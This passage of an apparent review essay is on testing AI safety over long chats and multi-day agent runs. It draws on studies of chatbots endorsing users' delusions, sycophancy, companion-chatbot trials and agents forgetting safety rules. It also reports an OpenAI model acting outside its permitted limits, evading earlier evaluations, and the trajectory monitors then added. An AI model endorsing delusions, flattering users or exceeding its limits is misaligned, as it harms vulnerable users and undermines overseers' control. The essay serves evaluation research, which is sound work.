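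Models also imitate their own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call this context pollution. In one real conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its first answer, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that answer was removed from the context.

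*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the idea as an inequality, for tasks that a user explains bit by bit:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

Huang and colleagues found mixed results in real conversations. Removing all of the model's earlier replies slightly lowered the quality of its next reply in the main test, since users sometimes refer back to earlier ones. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better and often matched the quality achieved with the full history. The tests measured quality, so they show that models rely too much on their own words, but not how often this makes them unsafe.

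### Feedback between the user and the chatbot

The remaining explanation is that users and chatbots reinforce each other. In the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in both directions, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions.

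Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which then decays by a constant proportion with every turn. There are separate totals for the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and the influence of each on its own later messages. For a chatbot reply, the formula is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁ × influence from the user + β₂ × influence from the chatbot's earlier replies

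Here β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each total affects the next reply. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to halve.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average addition to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

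A delusional message from the user strongly affects the next reply, but the effect nearly vanishes within a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier replies have a weaker effect at first, but it lasts longer and builds up because chatbots endorsed delusions more often than users did (in 28.6% of messages, compared with 15.3%). On average, these earlier replies roughly tripled the odds that the next one would endorse a delusion. This may reconcile the study with *The Assistant Axis*, which found that the latest user message mattered most, since that message can have the largest effect on a single reply while the chatbot's own replies sustain the pattern of endorsing delusions.

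A reply's influence has a half-life of 2.5 turns, so only about 6% of it remains after ten turns. A bad reply at turn 40 has almost no direct effect at turn 300. If the delusion is still there, later messages have kept renewing it. Mehta and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. A recovery test could be fairly short, since it can begin just after the bad reply.

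The model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence for a feedback loop, but it shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, and something the model leaves out could produce the same pattern. For example, if a conversation stays on a secret code for two hours, the chatbot may keep endorsing the code because of the subject rather than its own earlier replies. The labels were also imperfect, as most human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the "delusional" labels on chatbot messages.

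### Repairs, and how well they work

Each explanation suggests a fix. Developers can repeat important instructions during a conversation, or shorten the model's earlier replies. Shortening them could remove information the model needs to respond safely, because the safer models in the Lee experiment used the conversation history as evidence that Lee was ill. Keeping the user's messages in full and summarising only the model's replies might preserve most of that evidence, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* didn't test how this affects safety.

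*The Assistant Axis* reports that limiting how far a model's internal activity could move from the assistant persona reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. However, the paper measured that reduction on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so the result may not carry over to long conversations about a user's personal life. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's messages were.

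Soon after its August 2025 post, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. DelusionEval provides only weak evidence that this helps. Setting GPT-5.4 to high reasoning lowered its rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point fall to a 0.4-point rise.

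OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting later requests. It had also introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. The 50% improvement in long single conversations, mentioned earlier, was for suicide and self-harm, and the improvement for harm to others was 16%.

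OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain. If 50% means a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10%. It can't have started above 67%, because the result would exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the share started at 50% or lower. It could have started above 67% only if OpenAI meant that failures fell by half.

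On either of the first two readings, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests months after the 95% claim. The two sets of tests probably differed greatly in difficulty, and OpenAI designed the later ones around challenging cases, so the figures don't measure performance in ordinary use. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often its model responds safely to the same requests at several turn numbers, before and after each repair.

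## Harm that builds up in a person over weeks of use

Over weeks of use, people may come to depend on a chatbot, feel lonelier, see less of others or change what they believe. Replaying a recorded conversation with a new model can show how the model answers at turn 300, but not whether the person who wrote the messages has changed in these ways. To detect such changes, researchers have to recruit people and ask how they are doing weeks later.

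The conclusions researchers can draw from a trial depend on what they assigned at random. If they randomly assign some people a warm chatbot and others a cold one, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. Few researchers have randomised the amount of use. In most trials, they have randomised the kind of chatbot or conversation, and either fixed the amount of use or left it to the participants.

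### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The version at 1 was warm and talked about its own feelings, while the version at −1 was formal and impersonal.

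The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 (91%) reached the last session, and drop-out rates did not differ between groups. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

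In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in all groups, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-session test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot and missed the growing attachment. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the end of the study may explain some of it.

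Attachment peaked at a setting of 0.5 rather than 1, perhaps because participants found the most intense version off-putting. A tester who tried only that version, assuming that effects always rise with the dose, would underestimate the attachment that a milder one can cause. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about 0.3, closer to the peak than to the extreme. ICH E1 counts only patients who take the doses that doctors will prescribe, and evaluators have a similar reason to test the personality that a developer will release.

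Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting rose or fell. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. But about a quarter would land in this group if both measures moved at random, so the result doesn't mean that 23% became dependent.

The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. The researchers call this figure the number needed to harm, and it fell to 11 when they combined relationship-seeking with personal topics. The evidence for the figure of 23 is modest, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided one.

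A month with a warmer model had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or social lives. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how spread out participants' scores are.) People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session study suggests that the policy group improved and the personal group stayed the same, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

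After a month, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point measure of belief that AI is conscious or has feelings. The researchers found no clear effect a month after a single session.

Memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment. *Tailored to you* (2026), another experiment on personalised models, reports that closeness and disclosure of personal information rose from session to session in every group. Repeated contact may therefore matter more than the memory feature. But in the steering-vector trial, participants felt less understood by the chatbot over the month, so closeness doesn't always grow with time.

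### Agreement that makes friends seem less satisfying

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. About 84% of them completed every session, and 90% of the group without a chatbot completed both of its surveys.

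Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people, so an evaluator who measured only that time would have missed this difference.

Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating. It compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that sycophancy left people less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary use.

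### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave participants more freedom. They used ChatGPT for four weeks, each with a randomly assigned mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, enrolled 2,539 adults, of whom 981 (39%) finished. Every group used the chatbot.

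The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice and topic affected loneliness and dependence. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that voice chats protect users is relying on the earlier version. The trial could still have missed a small effect. With about 327 participants who finished in each communication mode, a simple comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

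The trial also showed that people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers had not randomised how much time people spent on it.

Few participants could have been heavy users. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, or about 13 hours in total. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day would reach 13 hours on the fourth day.

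### Why heavy users may be lonelier

Heavy chatbot use might be a result of loneliness rather than its cause. Similarly, if patients in a painkiller trial could choose their own dose, those who took the most would probably be in the most pain, even if the tablets worked.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict weaker connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots and that using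 them may also make people lonelier.

Repeated surveys help establish which change came first, but they can't rule out a shared cause. For example, a man whose marriage is failing may turn to a chatbot in March and report loneliness in June, after his wife has left.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. After an average of 12 months, 439 (37%) answered again, including 108 who had stopped using it. Those who remained more socially engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, and the estimated indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03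 standard deviations. The 743 people who didn't answer again could include both those who got bored and those who were harmed most.

Drop-out can remove the people of most interest from a long study. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a one-year follow-up of a trial in which one group talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another carried on as usual. Of the 149 people who had completed the trial, 114 responded to the follow-up. It found no lasting difference between the groups, but with 69 people in one and 45 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Among the 35 who didn't respond, 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who did.

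Suh and colleagues also found that frequency of use is an incomplete measure of exposure. They defined problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and that disrupts the rest of their life. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). They measured all three in the same survey, so the correlations don't show that emotional use causes problematic use. Researchers should still record why people use a chatbot as well as how often.

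### Randomising how long people go without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided self-selection by paying people to stop using AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to stop for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

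Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. Among the 442 participants who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends or relatives questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

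Drop-out weakens this result too. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for avoiding AI and the one-day group only $5.71. Drop-out alone could explain the difference if loneliness fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more among those who left the one-day group than among those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for drop-out, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

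The reduction in loneliness was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but was unrelated to minutes of use per day. The number of months of use may therefore matter more than the minutes per day, and a four-week trial with new users would miss that difference. However, people were not randomly assigned to sign up early, and those who did may differ in other ways.

Withdrawal trials will become more useful as non-users become rarer, and they don't require researchers to expose anyone to more AI use. But this one admitted only people willing to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week. Someone who can't bear to go two weeks without a chatbot would probably have refused.

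### Trials in which chatbots helped

A drug regulator weighs harms against benefits, and some trials of AI apps have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support well-being, at several institutions. Students who used it gained a stronger sense of belonging and closeness to their university, while the comparison group stayed about the same. This is evidence for the app, but it is only weak evidence about a general chatbot, which a user can steer towards anything.

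*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than just before, by an average of about 8 points. But the relief shrank over the week, and loneliness also fell from day to day in the control group. The study is therefore better evidence of short-term comfort than of a benefit that accumulates.

Longer comparisons have been less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia gave each of nearly 300 new students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), students who texted another student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

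*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. If the trial had ended after two weeks, its results would have included an effect that was gone a week later.

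### What these trials can exclude

If nobody who finished a trial had a serious event such as a psychotic episode, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of that event. The table shows this limit for the three trials that randomised the kind of chatbot or conversation and whose numbers are given above.

| Trial | Length | Finished, of those who started | Upper 95% limit if no finisher had a serious event |
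|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,820 of 1,996 | 0.16% |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 of 2,539 | 0.31% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (chatbot groups only) | 3 weeks | about 860 of 1,020 | 0.35% |

Among a billion users, 0.3% would be three million people. The limits are also based only on people who finished. If 16 of the 1,558 people who didn't finish the MIT and OpenAI trial had left because of a serious event, the true rate would have been 0.63%, about twice the 0.3% limit.

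Pooling the groups can make a trial look more reassuring than it is. In the steering-vector trial, only about 400 people began with both a relationship-seeking model and personal topics. About 360 of them would have finished, which gives an upper limit of 0.8% on the rate of harm for what may be the riskiest combination. Participants had a button for reporting harm and used it only for technical problems, but someone sliding into a delusion may not think anything is wrong.

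A four-week trial can't establish an upper limit on risk at six months without assuming that the hazard stays constant. Even then, a limit of 0.31% at four weeks becomes about 2% at six months. None of the randomised trials described here kept people on their assigned chatbot for more than six weeks, so none of their participants would count towards the six-month group in ICH E1.

A longer trial looks feasible. If about 9% of participants left every four weeks, as in the steering-vector trial, a six-month trial would need to start with about 1,800 people for 1,000 to finish. Drop-out might be much higher if participants weren't paid regularly.

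Average scores can't rule out rare, severe harm either. If one person in 200 got worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. A drop that small is well inside the narrow interval that Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health.

### The people whom trials leave out

Both four-week trials enrolled only adults, but Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. A trial of adults can't establish that an AI companion is safe for a 14-year-old.

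A study may include few or no people with psychosis even if no rule excludes them. If one adult in 200 has a psychotic illness and such people join online studies as often as anyone else, the steering-vector trial would have included about ten of them. Only about two of those would have discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking model.

Researchers would struggle to justify assigning a teenager or a person with psychosis to months with a chatbot they suspect could make them worse. But leaving these people out of trials doesn't protect them if they can open the same product at home, where nobody records what happens. Researchers could instead recruit vulnerable people who already use a chatbot and randomly give some of them a version with stronger safeguards. Clinicians could check on them every week and stop the trial under rules agreed in advance. Nobody would face more risk than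 they had already chosen, and the trial would show whether the safeguards work.

Taking a chatbot away needs similar care. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that mildly distressed users felt better mostly on the day of use and some got worse after they stopped. Researchers should therefore keep monitoring participants after their last conversation, as the fialuridine case also suggests.

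Observational studies can include people whom no trial would enrol. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how users responded when companies changed their AI companions. Users don't choose when these changes happen, which removes some of the self-selection, but the results mainly show the effects of disrupting a relationship with a chatbot rather than the effects of having one.

Interviews can reveal harms that a questionnaire would miss. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said chatbot use had led them to lose touch with reality. Many had begun with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense work on grand theories. Some lost sleep or money, damaged relationships or tried to patent their ideas. Nine volunteers can't show how common this is, but their accounts suggest that evaluators running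 a long trial should ask participants about sleep, spending and sudden large projects as well as loneliness.

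## Agents that work for hours or days

Longer runs are riskier even when an agent works alone overnight, without a user who might grow lonelier or feed it a delusion. The agent has more chances to do something it shouldn't, and nobody is there to stop it. It may also lose track of an instruction it received at the start, or take a series of steps that are each acceptable but lead to a result nobody would have approved.

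### More attempts, more chances to fail

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 500 attempts is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A test that stopped after 20 attempts would show a violation only about 2% of the time. The agent is no more likely to commit a violation on attempt 500 than on attempt 1, but a run of 500 attempts gives it many more opportunities to commit one.

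The attempts in one run are seldom independent, because they share a task, a history and the consequences of earlier mistakes. If they were independent, evaluators could test single attempts instead of long runs, just as they can test single turns instead of long chats when the hazard is constant.

Differences in risk between tasks can greatly change how many long runs contain a violation. Suppose 1% of tasks give the agent a 10% chance of a violation at each attempt, and the other 99% give it none. The average chance on the first attempt is 1 in 1,000. If every task had that same chance at each attempt, 39% of runs would contain a violation after 500 attempts. Here only 1% do, but people who assign one of the risky tasks will see a violation almost every time.

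Success rates cluster by task in a similar way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Nobody has shown that rule-breaking clusters as strongly, but it would be surprising if it didn't cluster at all.

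One mistake can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for the coding agent SWE-agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because the edits that fail tend to be harder. In the paper's model of a 100-step run, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run. About 10% of runs survive if the agent never corrects its errors, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step.

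The 39% figure can hold even if the risks at different opportunities aren't independent. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the risk at every opportunity is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever has happened so far, then the total risk over 500 opportunities is at least 39%. Their condition fails in the example above, because most tasks there carry no risk. To use the formula, an evaluator therefore has to show that the risk never falls below some minimum, and they can't show this from an average over many tasks.

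### Agents that don't give up

Runs also end, and a run that has ended can't go wrong any more. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models each attempt as having several possible outcomes. The agent may finish the task, stop safely (for example, by telling the user that the task is impossible), act outside its permitted limits, or carry on. If the chances stay constant, the probability that it acts outside its limits within *K* attempts is:

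(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Here *e* is the chance that the agent acts outside its limits at each attempt, and *h* is the chance that the run ends for any reason.

An agent with the same 1-in-1,000 risk of breaking a rule per attempt as before, and a 1% chance per attempt of finishing or stopping safely, has a total risk of about 9% over 500 attempts. If its chance of finishing or stopping safely is only 0.1% per attempt, the total risk rises to about 32% because the agent tends to keep going for longer.

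This makes impossible tasks particularly useful in a test. Using developers' published figures, Bouke estimates that unapproved coordination, one kind of violation, was about 47 times as common on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they solved. Some of that difference may be due to run length, since agents that can't solve a task run longer and have more time to misbehave.

Few evaluations record enough to separate these effects. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 treated a safe stop as a distinct outcome, and 79 counted a run that used up its budget as an ordinary failure. None reported everything needed to estimate how risk builds up from one attempt to the next.

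Comparing success on short and long tasks also can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at each moment if it hasn't failed yet, stays constant through a task, and concluded in 2026 that it falls. Zhao shows that the usual curve of success against task length can't support the later conclusion. Agents fail the hardest tasks early, which leaves the easier ones in the average. The average hazard can therefore fall even if the hazard rises within every task, much as it does when vulnerable users leave the group at risk.

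Zhao's alternative is to run the same task at two lengths and compare the steps that both versions share. In all four experiments, which used two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared first steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to work with. The tasks were artificial and scored for accuracy, so they don't measure safety, but the results are a reason to doubt that a model behaves the same in the first hour of a ten-hour job as it does in a one-hour job.

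### Instructions that stop working

Shen and colleagues tested whether agents still follow a safety rule after a long stretch of unrelated work. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. After many harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume the clean-up without repeating the rule. The researchers ran 103 scenarios five times each, with a short or long history, and with or without a reminder.

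GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases with a long history and no reminder, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three conditions. All seven models had more trouble recovering the rule from a long history than from a short one. A "long" history was only about 6,000 tokens, less than 1% of a one-million-token context window, so a run doesn't have to last for days for a model to fail this way.

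Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that agents became less likely to obey prohibitions as conversations grew longer, but kept following requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required reference number every time. A monitor that checked only for required actions would not have detected these failures. Across the models, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, but the number of turns made no detectable difference. A test with many very short turns may therefore miss the problem. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule at any length.

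Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. Rules against leaking passwords may last longer, since developers also train models to protect secrets. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) offers some support for this. Chen gave seven models a rule, had software summarise the history to save space, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule while the full history was available, but after the summary, models broke rules in 30% of cases. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, and by only 6 points for rules on serious matters, such as exposing personal data.

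The violations fairly clearly came from summaries that left out the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found a larger gap, with no violations after a faithful summary and a rate of 87% after one that omitted the limits. Chen deliberately used very short summaries and requests that conflicted with the rule, so the 30% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

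Chen's result with the full history seems to conflict with the 12.4% reported by Shen and colleagues, who didn't summarise anything either. The tasks may explain the difference. A request to email an outsider is an obvious reminder of a rule against emailing outsiders, but a request to tidy an inbox contains no reminder of a rule about approval.

Both studies found that restoring the rule works well. Chen's method copies the rule back into the context after every summary and reduced violations to zero. Shen and colleagues combined reminders with a check on each action before it takes effect, and GPT-5.5 then had no violations in 515 runs. Treating those runs as independent puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the violation rate, but they came from 103 scenarios, so about 3% is a safer limit.

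Lost memory can also lengthen a run. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes a fault that made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. An agent in that state has lost some of its instructions, and the longer run gives it more chances to break them.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. On Monday the agent deletes duplicate files, on Tuesday it shortens the time the company keeps backups, and on Wednesday it moves the remaining files to a cheaper service that makes no backups. A manager might approve each step on its own, but by Wednesday evening the three together have left the company with no second copy of its data.

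A grader that checks one action at a time would pass all three, even in a test long enough to include Wednesday. A longer test therefore helps only if the grader considers the whole trajectory. Shen and colleagues graded both the sequence of actions and the final state. Checking only the final state would have missed an agent that did something forbidden and then repaired it.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

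In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that during limited, monitored internal use, the model sometimes acted outside its permitted limits in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

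OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It trained the model to remember them, and the resulting version "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (runs). The company added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and made it easier for users to see what the agent had done.

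OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The episode is good evidence that a developer's existing tests can miss failures that appear in real work, but weaker evidence that longer tests would have caught them. One of the incidents developed over about an hour, during an internal test of the model's research ability, so a two-hour safety test might have revealed something similar. OpenAI adds that earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, so the old tests may have been adequate for those models but not for a more persistent one.

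OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the memory training contributed. It also doesn't say how many runs the clean weeks included, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious failures.

Evaluations built from incidents cover only failures that have already happened. But OpenAI reports that when the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in actual use, which is a better result than many evaluations have.

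### Does a test have to run as long as the real work?

OpenAI concludes that an evaluation should "reflect the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". This is a sensible way to estimate how often failures happen, but when long runs are uncommon, matching the distribution leaves few tests of them. If an evaluator copied the distribution of Claude Code turns, only about one in every 1,000 tests would last over 45 minutes. Evaluators can solve this by sampling long runs separately, as they can with long conversations, if they know what share of real use those runs make up.

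That share is hard to know before release, because the logs come from an older model and a more persistent successor will work longer on the same requests.

Evaluators can also find some failures without running a test as long as real use. Shen and colleagues found that agents forgot rules when given a prepared history of 6,000 tokens, and Chen found the same with a single summary. Testing persistence requires longer runs, because a test that limits runs to 20 attempts can't show what the agent would do at attempt 200. Evaluators should at least report how many runs reached the limit, because the outcome of those runs is unknown.

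METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent succeeds at in half its attempts, so it is not a guide to how long a safety test should be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

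Those 27 hours measure the task's difficulty. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent working five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. But an agent that handles one small request after another may run for a week without doing a task that would take a person more than ten minutes. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, but a safety evaluator has to count all the attempts and accumulated history.

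The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the trend continues, a set of tasks that matches today's horizon will cover only a tenth of the horizon a year from now.

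### How many multi-day runs a budget buys

The table assumes that a three-day run costs $1,000 and that the evaluator can run 100 at once. Real prices depend on the model and on how much text it processes. At $100 a run, the same budget would buy ten times as many runs.

| Budget | Independent runs | Time needed | Upper 95% limit if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 30 | 3 days | 10% |
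| $300,000 | 300 | 9 days | 1% |
| $3 million | 3,000 | 90 days | 0.1% |
| $30 million | 30,000 | 900 days | 0.01% |

Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If customers start 10,000 such runs a week, a rate just under that limit means nearly 1,000 weekly failures. A large developer could complete 300 test runs, and perhaps 3,000 with more machines. The number of runs in the last row is impractical for almost any release, and a failure rate of 0.01% would still mean one failure a week.

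Repeating the same tasks gives a weaker upper limit on the failure rate than running different ones. METR runs each task six times. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67. If safety failures cluster as strongly, 300 runs on 50 tasks would be as informative as about 70 independent runs, and the upper limit would be about 4% rather than 1%. Running 300 different tasks once each avoids this, but someone has to write them, and a realistic three-day task takes much longer to write than a one-turn prompt.

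Longer runs are also more likely to break. If a test environment has a 10% chance of breaking each day, 27% of three-day runs and 52% of seven-day runs won't finish. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, and the process takes about a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, partly because the software that runs the tasks fails and partly because people have to check suspicious results.

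An agent can break its own test environment by deleting the wrong files or using up all the memory. If evaluators discard the runs that stop this way and start again, they may lose some of the failures they are looking for. They should find out why each run stopped before leaving it out of the count, as researchers should with patients who leave a drug trial.

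## Replaying and simulating long conversations before release

Instead of waiting for long use, developers can imitate it by replaying recorded conversations or by having another AI model play the user. Replayed messages come from real people, who can't react to the new model, while a simulated user can react to it but may not react as a person would.

### How replay works and how well it forecasts

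Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version of replay, which has five steps:

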